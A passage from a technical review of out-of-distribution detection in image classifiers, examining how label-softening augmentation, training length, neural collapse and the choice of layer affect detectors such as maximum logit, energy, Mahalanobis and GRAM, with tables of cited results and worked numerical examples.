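| Random erasing | 86.54 | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.04 | 86.8 | 85.7 |
| Weight averaging | 86.40 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Label smoothing | 86.87 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Mixup alone | 87.11 | 86.5 | 86.1 |
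| CutMix alone | 86.30 | 82.5 | 85.2 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 86.86 | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| Label smoothing, mixup and CutMix | 86.92 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| Full second-generation recipe | 88.08 | 82.0 | 86.6 |

Only the ingredients that change the label do much harm to detection with the maximum logit. KNN's performance changes by about one point at most, except with CutMix alone, which lowers it by 1.4 points. The full recipe lowers the maximum logit's performance by five points and leaves KNN's unchanged.

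The damage from mixup and CutMix grows with their strength. Plain mixup lowered the average AUROC only to 86.5% in the mildest setting Xiong tried, but to 81.8% in the strongest. Label smoothing has a less regular effect. AUROC fell to 84.0% when 10% of the label went to the other classes, to 84.7% at 50%, and to 81.3% at 95%, where accuracy also collapsed.

Xiong's tables are inconsistent about which results belong to label smoothing and which to mixup. On ImageNet-200, two tables comparing ways to fix mixup, one in the paper and one in the supplement, list for mixup the figures that the ingredient-by-ingredient results list for label smoothing. This is probably a copying error, because Xiong's other ImageNet-200 tables support the figures used above. On CIFAR-10, one table swaps the two ingredients' results relative to another, so it isn't clear which ingredient lowers the maximum logit's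 performance by about 5 points and which by about 3. On CIFAR-100, mixup is clearly worse, with a loss of 5 points compared with 1 for label smoothing.

### Why softer labels hurt the largest logit

The explanation starts with the gradient of the classification loss. For the logit of class $k$, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives the class and $y_k$ is its share of the label. Training moves the logit in the opposite direction to the gradient. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. With an ordinary label, the gradient is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so training raises the logit further. With label smoothing, the target is about 0.90 and the gradient is +0.05, so training lowers it. Mixup has the same effect on a blended image, whose larger share of the label may be only 0.7.

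Lowering the maximum logit doesn't hurt detection if it drops by the same amount for every input, because the ranking stays the same. Xiong measured the relative drop on ImageNet-200 and found that with label smoothing or mixup it was larger for ID images than for OOD images. A plausible reason is that softer labels limit the logits of the images on which the network would otherwise become very confident, and most of those are ID. With random erasing or TrivialAugment, the logits hardly changed.

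Suppose three ID images have maximum logits of 20, 14 and 10, and three OOD images have 12, 9 and 8. The ID image has the higher logit in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. If the ID logits shrink by 40%, to 12, 8.4 and 6, and the OOD logits shrink by 20%, to 9.6, 7.2 and 6.4, the ID image has the higher logit in only five pairs and the AUROC falls to 56%. If both groups shrank by 40%, the AUROC would still be 89%.

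Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet-1k. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, the maximum logit's FPR95 was 30.62% for the original ResNet-50, 57.70% with MixUp, 70.93% with CutMix and 77.52% with the second-generation recipe. ReAct's FPR95 rose even more, from 16.75% to 88.55%, because the newer recipes also remove the activation pattern that its clipping relies on.

The energy score probably suffers more than the maximum logit because it sums over all 1,000 classes. The second-generation ResNet-50 has an expected calibration error of 41%, meaning that its confidence differs from its accuracy by 41 points on average. If it is underconfident throughout, its average top probability is only about 40%. At that probability, if all the other logits are equal, the largest logit is just 6.5 above them, and the other 999 classes together contribute about 60% of the sum of exponentials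 in the energy score.

For example, suppose an ID image has one logit of 5 and an OOD image has one logit of 3, with the other 999 logits at 0 for both. Their energy scores are 7.05 and 6.93. If the OOD image's other logits were 0.2 instead of 0, its energy score would be 7.12, and the ranking would reverse. The maximum logit would still rank them correctly. With top logits of 15 and 10, the same shift would change the OOD image's energy score by about 0.01.

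### What label smoothing does to the degree of collapse

Label smoothing should push a network towards neural collapse, at least in the directions that the classifier head uses. With a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling as the correct logit grows, so two images of the same class can end up at very different distances from the decision boundary. With 1,000 classes and 10% smoothing, the loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 0.9001 and every other class has 0.0001. The correct logit is then log(9001), or 9.1, above each of the others. Every image in the class has this same target, so training widens the gap for images that fall short and narrows it for those that overshoot, which reduces the spread within the class. The loss doesn't restrict directions that leave the logits unchanged.

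The measurements by Krumpl and colleagues do not settle whether this happens in practice. On ImageNet test images, the second-generation ResNet-50's features have 4.2 times less total variance than the original network's and are on average 2.9 times shorter. About a hundred times as many activations are close to zero. MixUp and CutMix also shorten the features and reduce their variance, but by less. Krumpl and colleagues call this compression.

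However, total variance includes the spread both between and within classes. Dividing every feature by 2.9 would reduce both by a factor of 8.5 and leave the collapse ratio unchanged. The actual variance fell by less than that, so the features are more spread out relative to their length than before. Their effective number of dimensions also roughly doubled, which either evenly spaced class means or more variation within classes would produce. The second-generation recipe combines label smoothing with mixup, CutMix and much else, so these figures can't isolate the effect of smoothing.

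### Retraining only the last layer

If most of the damage is in the logits, it should be possible to repair it without touching the feature extractor. Xiong's method, AugDelete, works as follows:

1. Pass the training images through the frozen feature extractor once and store their features.
2. Retrain the weights and biases of the last layer on these features for 15 epochs, with ordinary labels and no mixing.
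3. Use the new layer for both classification and detection.

On the second-generation ResNet-50, this restores the maximum logit's AUROC to the older network's level and lowers accuracy by 0.6 points. FPR95 falls from 84.75% to 63.11%, still above the older network's 53.02%. Using 10% of the training images already gives a large improvement, and using more than 20% to 30% adds nothing. KNN's results stay the same because the features are unchanged.

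The repair also works on transformers, and it changes how to interpret the earlier comparisons between architectures. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC from Xiong's supplement for torchvision's two transformers, before and after retraining.

| Network | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Maximum logit | 68.30 / 83.54 | 79.83 / 91.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | Energy | 62.41 / 78.98 | 80.13 / 92.69 |
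| Swin-T | Maximum logit | 75.66 / 84.80 | 81.01 / 90.96 |
| Swin-T | Energy | 73.23 / 81.32 | 80.78 / 91.40 |
| Swin-T | ASH | 67.91 / 71.93 | 78.46 / 89.30 |

On the ViT, the energy score reaches the same level as relative Mahalanobis, which had 80.04% and 92.59% in the earlier comparison of ASH with distance scores. Much of the distance scores' advantage on this network therefore comes from not using the last layer, which was trained with softened labels. ASH improves a lot on Swin-T but still does worse than the energy score without ASH, as expected for a network with signed features.

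Some of the damage from the training recipe is in the features, so retraining the last layer doesn't repair all of it. On ImageNet-200, retraining the last layer recovered 4.4 of the 5 points that the maximum logit had lost under the full recipe, but less than 1 of the 3 points it had lost under label smoothing alone. Retraining the whole network without the harmful ingredients gave about the same AUROC as retraining only the last layer on the ResNet-50, and a lower AUROC on Swin-T.

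For networks trained from scratch, Xiong proposes AugRevise, a revised recipe that keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing and changes mixup. The more evenly two images are blended, the more the result looks like an OOD image, so Xiong uses blended images as stand-ins for OOD inputs. An extra loss trains the network to give blended images lower energy scores than clean ones, with a target gap of log 2 (about 0.69) for an even blend. After training, AugDelete retrains the last layer.

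On ImageNet-200, AugRevise reached an average AUROC of 87.88% with the maximum logit, compared with 87.00% for the original recipe, and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Adding label smoothing back lowered the AUROC to 87.17%. On ImageNet-1k, the maximum logit gained 1.8 points and KNN gained 1.9. These gains are modest, but they show that a recipe can improve both accuracy and detection.

### Augmentation that leaves the label alone

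OpenOOD v1.5 (Zhang et al.) concluded that data augmentation helps detection, which seems to contradict all this. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC for some of its ImageNet-1k ResNet-50s.

| Training | Softmax baseline | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.38 / 93.67 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| StyleAugment | 75.78 / 85.73 | 76.70 / 91.88 | 78.21 / 94.90 |
| RandAugment | 76.60 / 85.27 | 78.30 / 93.50 | 79.81 / 95.01 |
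| AugMix | 77.49 / 86.67 | 79.94 / 93.70 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
| PixMix | 76.86 / 85.63 | 79.12 / 91.59 | 78.92 / 92.17 |
| RegMixup | 77.04 / 86.31 | 77.68 / 92.45 | 78.45 / 95.35 |

AugMix raises ASH's near-OOD AUROC by 4 points, to the highest figure in the benchmark. It blends several distorted copies of the same image and leaves the label unchanged. StyleAugment, RandAugment and PixMix also leave the label unchanged, although PixMix blends training images with unrelated patterned pictures. AugMix's gain is therefore consistent with Xiong's findings, which attribute the harm to changes in the label.

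However, image-only augmentation can harm detection. PixMix lowers ASH's far-OOD AUROC by 3.6 points, and StyleAugment lowers ReAct's by 1.8. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Xiong found that TrivialAugment raised the maximum logit's AUROC by more than 4 points on both near-OOD and far-OOD sets.

Part of the gain from AugMix may also come from longer training. The AugMix network in the collection used by Krumpl and colleagues trained for 180 epochs, about twice as long as the original recipe. It is probably the same network as the one in OpenOOD v1.5, since both have an accuracy of 77.63%. On ImageNet-200, where OpenOOD's standard schedule is 100 epochs, AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC by only 0.5 points.

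Zhang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that augmentation helps because training on more varied images makes the network rely less on incidental patterns, such as fine textures, which OOD images may share.

RegMixup is a borderline case. It trains on blended images with blended labels, as mixup does, but adds this loss to the ordinary loss on clean images instead of replacing it:

$$L_{\text{RegMixup}} = L(\text{clean image, ordinary label}) + L(\text{blended image, blended label})$$

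With RegMixup, the network still learns to be fully confident on clean images. Its detection results fall between those of mixup and image-only augmentation. In OpenOOD v1.5, RegMixup improves the softmax baseline by about a point on ImageNet-1k but lowers ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 from 82.38% to 79.38%. Over the 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested, RegMixup averages 88.14% AUROC, about one point below the original recipe and four above mixup.

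Xiong found that on ImageNet-200, RegMixup with the strongest blending matched the original recipe at detection with the maximum logit and was 1.2 points more accurate. With the mildest blending, the average AUROC fell from 87.0% to 81.5%. With plain mixup, by contrast, stronger blending does more harm, and there is no obvious explanation for the difference.

### Distillation

Knowledge distillation also replaces ordinary labels with softer ones, the output probabilities of a teacher network. Unlike label smoothing, it gives each image its own target. A teacher might label one photograph of a husky as 70% husky and 25% malamute, and another as 99% husky. The targets therefore contain information about how typical each image is of its class, and label smoothing removes such differences between images.

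Galil and colleagues found that distillation consistently improved detection, but this is weak evidence that it helps feature-space detectors. The result comes mainly from the maximum softmax probability, which also held up fairly well under the newer torchvision recipe. DeiT, the distilled ViT in the NECO experiments, gave poor results with both the norm score and the maximum logit. Distillation may not be the cause, because DeiT's recipe also includes label smoothing, mixup and CutMix.

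The evidence for learning from a teacher's features is somewhat better, and comes from the single-domain ResNet-50s that Yang, Kar and colleagues trained with a DINOv2 teacher. Their method transfers information that the labels leave out, whereas ordinary distillation transfers only the teacher's predictions for the ID classes.

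## Does longer training help or harm detection?

The second-generation torchvision recipe also trains for longer, which alone could change a network's features. A network keeps changing well after it classifies every training image correctly, because the usual classification loss never reaches zero. The loss for an image is minus the log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is 0.105 at a probability of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. Training can keep lowering it by making the features longer or by moving them closer to their class mean.

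### After training error reaches zero

Networks tend to learn typical images first. The images they learn last are mislabelled or atypical, such as an animal half hidden behind a fence. The patterns that identify the rest of the class don't work for these images, so the network has to memorise them.

Longer training tightens the class clusters, but mainly for the training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran trained three types of convolutional network on five small image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. In every case, the features of new images stayed clearly spread around their class means. Increasing the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images made the clusters of new images tighter and the clusters of training images looser. How tightly training images cluster is therefore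 a poor guide to how tightly new ID images will cluster.

They also explain why complete collapse on new images would be undesirable. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups, animals and objects, and every new image then lands on one of two points. A second classifier using those features can assign only one kind to each point, so it gets at most 20% of the images right. A detector likewise couldn't distinguish an eleventh kind of image from the others if it also landed on one of the two points.

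Longer training should improve detection if it tightens the ID clusters and leaves unfamiliar inputs where they are. NECO relies on a claim by Ben Ammar and colleagues that OOD features become orthogonal to the class means as training advances, which also suggests that longer training helps. But if late training discards information or makes the network more confident about unusual inputs, detection should peak early and then get worse.

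### A peak before the end of training

*Unleashing Mask* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured the energy score's FPR95 throughout training on CIFAR-10 and found better detection around epoch 60 than at epoch 100. The test loss was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting, and stopping when the test loss starts to rise would have missed the peak. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100 and with other architectures and learning-rate schedules.

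After epoch 60, the network became more confident on both ID and OOD images, and the two sets of energy scores overlapped more. The training images it still misclassified at epoch 60 were mostly atypical and close to the decision boundary. Zhu and colleagues concluded that memorising these images harms detection.

The earlier two-class example shows how this could happen. The head has weights (1, 0) for class A and (−1, 0) for class B, so the mean of class A at (2, 0) and the unfamiliar input at (2, 3) both have a largest logit of 2. An atypical image of class A at (−0.5, 2) would have logits of −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so the head would misclassify it. Changing the weights to (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) corrects this by making the logits 0.5 and −0.5. But it also raises the unfamiliar input's largest logit to 3.5, while the mean of class A stays at 2. The maximum logit now ranks the unfamiliar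 input as more familiar than a typical member of A. The Mahalanobis distances don't change, because the features haven't moved.

To undo the memorisation, Zhu and colleagues propose a method called Unleashing Mask:

1. Switch off a small, randomly chosen share of the trained network's weights. The damaged network misclassifies some training images, mostly atypical ones.
2. Record its average loss on the ID training data.
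3. Fine-tune the original network until its loss matches that value. When the loss is too low, the updates raise it, so the network forgets the images it had memorised.

On CIFAR-10, this cut the energy score's average FPR95 from 42.69% to 33.29% and lowered accuracy from 94.01% to 92.80%. A variant that learns which weights to switch off, without changing their values, reached an FPR95 of 30.71% with no loss of accuracy.

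The gains depend on the dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, whose images resemble CIFAR-10's, FPR95 barely changed (54.65% before, 54.62% after) and AUROC fell slightly. On Textures, FPR95 fell from 57.09% to 41.61%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the method lowered FPR95 by about 4 points but left AUROC unchanged. Accuracy dropped from 74.86% to 64.55%, because CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class and the method makes the network forget the atypical ones.

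Comparing the best checkpoint of a run with the last one also exaggerates the harm from longer training, because the best of many checkpoints is always at least as good as the last, even if the results only fluctuate at random. *Average of Pruning* (2023) reports that AUROC varies sharply between neighbouring checkpoints late in training, and that averaging the weights makes it much more stable. This fits the small gain from weight averaging in Xiong's ingredient tests. *Unleashing Mask* provides better evidence than the checkpoint comparison, because its method sets the target loss from ID data alone.

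### Reaching collapse in fewer epochs

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scaled the features of ResNets to unit length during training. The networks reached neural collapse early and detected OOD inputs at least as well as the benchmark, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which scores an input by how densely ID features surround it. They did so in a small fraction of the benchmark's training time. Detection performance also varied less with the random starting weights, because the worst network in repeated runs improved substantially.

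Unit-length features collapse sooner because the network can no longer lower the loss by making them longer. In the two-class example, a feature at (2, 1) has a gap of 4 between its two logits and lies about 27 degrees from its class weight. Doubling its length raises the gap to 8 without changing the angle. At unit length, the gap is 1.79 at that angle and reaches its maximum of 2 only when the feature points exactly along the weight. So training has to reduce the angle, which pulls the features of a class together.

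In ResNet-18 runs of 350 epochs, Haas and colleagues found that AUROC rose with the degree of collapse, although too much collapse lowered it slightly. They did not claim that collapse fully explains detection. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) emphasise feature length more in a follow-up that needed 60 epochs for a ResNet-18 and 100 for a ResNet-50. They argue that normalisation stops collapse from constraining feature length, so the features keep more information.

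Later papers cite this work as evidence for opposite conclusions. Ben Ammar and colleagues' NECO paper cites it for the claim that collapsed models detect better, while Yang and colleagues' single-domain study cites it for the claim that nearly collapsed features separate OOD inputs worse. Neither conclusion follows from the short schedules alone, because normalisation changes the features as well as the speed of collapse. Experiments that directly control the degree of collapse also disagree. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* reports better detection with stronger collapse, while *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports worse detection after training with a loss that forces tight clusters.

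### Widening the network instead of training longer

Another way to fit every training image is to use a larger network. As networks grow, test error often falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the network can just fit the training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes it in terms of effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training also raises this number, so double descent can appear as the number of epochs increases.

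Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked whether detection follows the same curve. They proved that it does for a simple binary classifier fitted by least squares to Gaussian data. Their OOD risk measures how far the classifier's outputs are from the ideal, which is to be confident on ID inputs and undecided on OOD ones. With $n$ training examples and $p$ features in use, the expected risk grows with the factor

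$$\frac{p}{n-p-1} \quad (p \le n-2), \qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1} \quad (p \ge n+2)$$

With 100 training examples, the factor is about 1 for 50 features, 10 for 90 features and 98 for 98 features. It then falls to 11 for 110 features and about 1 for 200. The factor multiplies the sum of the noise in the training data and the signal in the features left out, so noisier data gives a higher peak.

They then trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at widths from 1 to 128, five times each. To make the peak visible, they changed 20% of the training labels at random, and they trained the convolutional networks for 4,000 epochs so that every width converged. For each architecture, they compared the best small network, below the peak, with the widest one. The table gives AUROC on SUN, a set of scene photographs, for the small network and then the wide one. The collapse ratio is the small network's ratio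 of within-class to between-class variability divided by the wide network's, so a value above 1 means the wide network collapsed further.

| Network | Collapse ratio | Softmax baseline | Energy | ReAct | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-block CNN | 0.88 | 76.09 → 75.08 | 68.08 → 59.73 | 59.12 → 47.49 | 59.94 → 59.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.96 | 71.18 → 75.82 | 69.11 → 72.46 | 69.57 → 71.83 | 66.54 → 74.44 |
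| Swin | 1.70 | 58.82 → 67.91 | 60.12 → 70.79 | 60.16 → 71.15 | 60.68 → 71.69 |
| ViT | 2.32 | 66.28 → 64.87 | 64.79 → 70.50 | 64.51 → 70.51 | 63.14 → 72.25 |

When the wide network has collapsed further, the energy score, ReAct and ViM all improve, and ViM improves the most. The CNN's features spread out more at full width, where the energy score loses 8 points and ReAct loses 12. Accuracy is a worse guide to detection than collapse. The wide ViT is only 0.89 times as accurate as the small one, yet three of the four scores detect better on it.

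These results cover only four architectures, and training on wrong labels makes the networks unusually poor detectors. The softmax baseline never exceeds 77% on SUN in the table, whereas it reached 90.00% in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, who trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. Width also differs from training time, because a wider network has more feature directions in which unfamiliar inputs can differ from ID ones, while longer training adds no directions and may leave the network using fewer of them.

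### When some labels are wrong

Longer training is riskier when some labels are wrong, because a network that reaches zero training error has memorised those labels. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) compares final and early-stopped checkpoints of networks trained on noisy labels. Early stopping improved detection for almost all methods.

Early stopping did not make detection more robust in every sense. Early-stopped networks started with better detection, but label noise sometimes reduced it faster, for a given drop in accuracy, than in networks trained without early stopping.

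Label noise also affects detectors that compute statistics for each class. GRAM did better with statistics from a clean validation set than from the larger but noisy training set. OpenMax, which compares an input's logits with the typical logits of each class, consistently did better with the noisy training set. For some detectors, then, the benefit of more images can outweigh the harm from wrong labels.

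### Longer schedules on larger datasets

In Xiong's ResNet-18 experiments on ImageNet-200, changing only the length of training barely affected the maximum logit's AUROC and changed KNN's by no more than about one point. In the SCALE experiments by Xu and colleagues on ImageNet-1k, ten extra epochs of ordinary training raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.3 points.

These results don't necessarily contradict the peak on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small images, and a modern network can fit all of them within a normal schedule. ImageNet-200 has about five times as many, and random cropping shows the network a different version of each one in every epoch, so training may stop before the network has memorised many atypical images. An extra epoch would then mostly improve how well it classifies typical images, which should help both accuracy and detection. Zhu and colleagues also reported that their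 forgetting method improved detection on an ImageNet network, so larger datasets may reduce the harm from memorisation without removing it.

The effect of longer training also depends on whether the network was pretrained. When a network is trained from random weights, detection improves at first because the network is still learning features. A pretrained network already has rich features and can start losing them as soon as it is fine-tuned on a narrow dataset. This happened to DINOv2 in the single-domain study, so the Mahalanobis score may detect OOD images from other domains best before any fine-tuning.

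Fine-tuned language models show a similar decline. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) tests text classifiers at checkpoints from 1,000 to 20,000 training steps. Longer training made detection worse for every combination of detector and pretrained model except the Mahalanobis score on one model.

### Which scores gain and which lose

Late training usually hurts logit-based scores most, because it raises the network's confidence on all kinds of inputs. On CIFAR-10, the energy score got worse at detection after epoch 60. The performance of activation-shaping detectors tends to track the energy score's, since most of them compute an energy score as their last step. In the width experiments by Ben Ammar and colleagues, ASH's pruning-only version stayed within a point of the energy score on every wide network.

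This problem affects distance and residual scores less, because large logits don't affect them directly. One of the single-domain ResNet-50s, a colon tissue classifier trained for 300 epochs, is almost completely collapsed, with only 0.9% of the variance of its training features lying within classes. When the detector catches 95% of images from other domains, the Mahalanobis score wrongly flags 12.67% of ID images and the energy score flags 70.74%. Collapse doesn't always make logit-based scores this poor, though. A clothing classifier with 2.8% of its variance within classes had false positive rates of 6.34% with the Mahalanobis score and 15.78% with the energy score. Both networks are final checkpoints, so they don't show whether either score was better earlier in training.

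None of these studies tracks activation shaping, distance, residual and norm scores together, epoch by epoch, on a network trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k. The experiments on text classifiers come closest. On the exceptional model, the ranking of detectors changed with training length alone. Before 10,000 steps, the best detector was TRUSTED, which scores an input by how central its features are among those of the training texts. After 10,000 steps, the Mahalanobis score overtook it.

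## Which layer should the score read?

Nearly every detector so far uses the penultimate features or the logits. Training fits those layers most closely to the ID classes, and narrow training can remove much of the information that doesn't help separate those classes. An unfamiliar image with ordinary penultimate features may therefore still have unusual features several layers earlier.

### The extractor and the tunnel

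Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained fully connected networks, ResNets and VGGs (convolutional networks without skip connections) on small images and took two measurements at every layer:

- Linear-probe accuracy: they froze the network, trained a new linear classifier on that layer's output and recorded its accuracy.
- Numerical rank: they counted the singular values of the layer's covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest one. This is roughly the number of directions the features use.

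In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy by layer 7. The remaining layers add very little accuracy, and the rank falls to about ten, the number of classes. Features of images in the same class move closer together and the class centres move apart, much as in neural collapse, except that here the change happens from layer to layer. Masarczyk and colleagues call the earlier layers the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel.

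The tunnel formed within the first 75 training steps, when the rank of the deeper layers dropped to near the number of classes. The rank stayed there, so stopping training early would not avoid the tunnel. But resetting the tunnel layers' weights to their initial values badly damaged accuracy, even though those weights had changed much less than the extractor's.

Probes trained on ten classes of CIFAR-100 measured what the tunnel discards in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The probes usually did best on the last layer before the tunnel. In later layers, their accuracy on the new classes fell along with the rank.

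Deeper networks have longer tunnels. In fully connected networks of every depth, the tunnel started at the fourth layer, so extra layers only lengthened it. Wider networks usually had longer tunnels too, although ResNet-34 was an exception. More classes shorten the tunnel. A ResNet-34's extractor took up 19 layers for three CIFAR-10 classes, 21 for all ten, and 31 for CIFAR-100's hundred classes. More images of the same ten classes did not lengthen the extractor.

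### Varied training data shortens the tunnel

All of those networks were trained on 32×32-pixel images. Harun, Lee and colleagues suspected that this exaggerated the effect. For *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), they trained 64 networks, including ViTs, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and fitted 8,604 probes to the networks' layers.

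Their main measure is transfer accuracy at the penultimate layer as a percentage of transfer accuracy at the best layer. If a probe for flower species reaches 60% at its best layer and 45% at the penultimate one, the network retains 75%. The table gives averages for three paired comparisons.

| Change | Transfer accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips | 64.26% → 78.41% |
| Cutting a VGG from 17 layers to 11 | 69.41% → 89.19% |
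| Removing the first two pooling steps from a VGG | 64.85% → 84.40% |

Resolution had a smaller effect on this measure, but in one 17-layer VGG, training on 224-pixel images instead of 32-pixel ones cut the tunnel from eight layers to four. Spreading a fixed 10,000 images over 100 classes instead of 10 also shortened the tunnel a lot, while adding images per class did little. The choice between a convolutional network and a ViT mattered least of the eight variables compared.

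Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% and only four had no real tunnel. But when Harun and colleagues probed eight public ImageNet-1k networks, they found no tunnel in most of them and only a weak one in the two ResNet-50s.

### From transfer to detection

These results suggest that unfamiliar images should be easier to detect from a middle layer of a CIFAR classifier than from its final layer, and that using a middle layer should help much less with an ImageNet classifier. In the earlier two-class example, the vertical coordinate that distinguishes the unfamiliar input might last through the extractor and then shrink towards zero in the tunnel.

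However, a layer can be excellent for transfer but poor for detection. A linear probe can find the directions that separate new classes because it learns from labelled examples of them, which a detector doesn't have. Middle layers also respond to lighting, background and texture, which vary a great deal among ID images, and this variation may hide the useful signal in a score that sums over the whole layer.

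### An energy score at every layer

Guglielmo and Masana (2025) tested detection directly in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They applied the energy formula to each hidden layer's activations, as if those were logits, then used the test images to pick the best layer. In some layers, OOD images scored as more familiar than in-distribution images, so they also used the test images to choose whether high or low scores indicate OOD. The results are therefore an upper limit on what this score could achieve with one hidden layer. The table gives AUROC for the ordinary energy score and then for the best hidden layer. The first column uses a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1k.

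| ID data and test sets | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 87.58 → 90.25 | 97.39 → 87.43 | 90.91 → 79.38 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 91.21 → 96.00 | 98.91 → 99.74 | 93.90 → 96.14 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.91 → 71.57 | 87.46 → 84.21 | 88.81 → 81.38 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 79.77 → 86.08 | 86.91 → 99.80 | 87.23 → 97.98 |
| ImageNet-1k, near | 75.89 → 79.04 | 65.16 → 85.24 | 62.93 → 74.06 |
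| ImageNet-1k, far | 89.47 → 89.75 | 81.65 → 94.49 | 78.71 → 88.43 |

With the ImageNet-200 results included, the best hidden layer beats the logits in 10 of 12 far-OOD comparisons but only 6 of 12 near-OOD ones. So hidden layers help with images that look different from the ID data, but they have no consistent advantage over the logits on images that resemble it, even when the layer is chosen perfectly.

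The large ImageNet-1k gains from reading a hidden layer of EfficientNet and the ViT seem to contradict the tunnel results, which predict small gains there. For the ViT, poor logits are a more likely explanation than a tunnel. Their energy score almost matches the one Xiong measured on torchvision's ViT-B/16 before retraining its last layer, and retraining raised that score well above the best hidden layer's score here. The penultimate features had therefore kept the information, and the hidden layer's gain came mostly from avoiding a damaged last layer. On the ResNet-50, whose logits are better, the best hidden layer adds 3 points on near-OOD sets and 0.3 on far-OOD sets, about what one would expect from a weak tunnel.

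Hidden layers are also very good at detecting corrupted images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best hidden layer separated images with added Gaussian noise from clean ones with an AUROC of 99.65%, against 84.39% for the logits. For brightness changes, the figures were 82.98% and 56.51%. But corrupted images are still ID, and a detector that reads these layers would reject many that the classifier may well handle correctly.

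The best layer also differed between OOD sets and varied slightly between training runs. It tended to be late in the network for unfamiliar classes, while several early layers did well for corruptions.

### Reading transformers layer by layer

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, examined seven kinds of pretrained image model, including CLIP, DINOv2 and ordinary supervised ViTs. They passed each layer's features through the network's final head, or through the projection that CLIP uses to compare images with captions, and took the largest softmax probability as the score.

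The last layer was usually the best single layer to score. Exceptions were rare and specific to one model. For example, the third layer of DINOv2 had a lower FPR95 than its last.

The design favours the last layer because the head was trained only on that layer's features. A middle layer may contain plenty of information in a form that the head can't use. The finding therefore applies to scores that reuse the head, but doesn't show whether a distance score fitted separately to each layer would do better.

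### Mahalanobis distances from several layers

In the original Mahalanobis paper, Kimin Lee and colleagues used several layers instead of choosing one. They measured the distance to the nearest class mean at each layer, then fitted a logistic regression to weight those distances and combine them into one score.

Fitting the weights requires OOD examples. Sastry and Oore (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* that the fitted weights don't transfer to other kinds of OOD data or to other networks. Lee's detector also got worse when it was tuned on artificially altered ID images instead of real OOD ones.

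In OpenOOD v1.5, the layer ensemble does worse than the ordinary Mahalanobis score on all four ID datasets, for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1k, near-OOD AUROC falls from 55.44% with the penultimate layer alone to 49.67% with the ensemble, which is about chance. On CIFAR-10 it falls much more, from 84.20% to 60.43%.

Adding uninformative layers can cause a drop this large. Suppose one layer's score separates ID from OOD images by two standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 92%. If we add the scores of three other layers that have the same spread but carry only independent noise, the separation stays the same while the standard deviation doubles, and the AUROC falls to 76%. Near-OOD images share most of their textures and colours with the ID data, so the early layers' scores may be almost pure noise for them. Guglielmo and Masana suggest another cause, that hidden-layer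 features don't follow the Gaussian distributions that the distance assumes.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the ensemble beat the energy score on handwritten digits, 99.17% to 94.32%. But it reached only 52.47% on textures, which one might expect early layers to detect. *Don't Collapse Your Features* got good CIFAR-10 results by joining the features of a middle and a late block, though it also trained a final scoring step on real OOD images.

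### GRAM looks for unusual combinations of channels

GRAM, from Sastry and Oore, also reads many layers, but it needs only ID data. It uses the Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same places in the image. If $F_l$ holds the activations of layer $l$, with one row per channel and one column per position, then

$$G_l = F_l F_l^\top, \qquad G_l^{p} = \bigl(F_l^{p}\,(F_l^{p})^\top\bigr)^{1/p}$$

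where the powers apply to each entry separately. Higher values of $p$ put more weight on the strongest activations, and GRAM uses every $p$ from 1 to 10. The method then works as follows:

1. For each class, take the training images that the network assigns to it, and record the smallest and largest value of every Gram entry at every layer.
2. For a new image, look up the ranges for its predicted class. An entry inside its range counts as zero. An entry outside counts as the relative distance to the nearer end.
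3. Add up these deviations within each layer, and divide by the layer's average deviation on held-out ID images, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Add the layers together. A high total means OOD.

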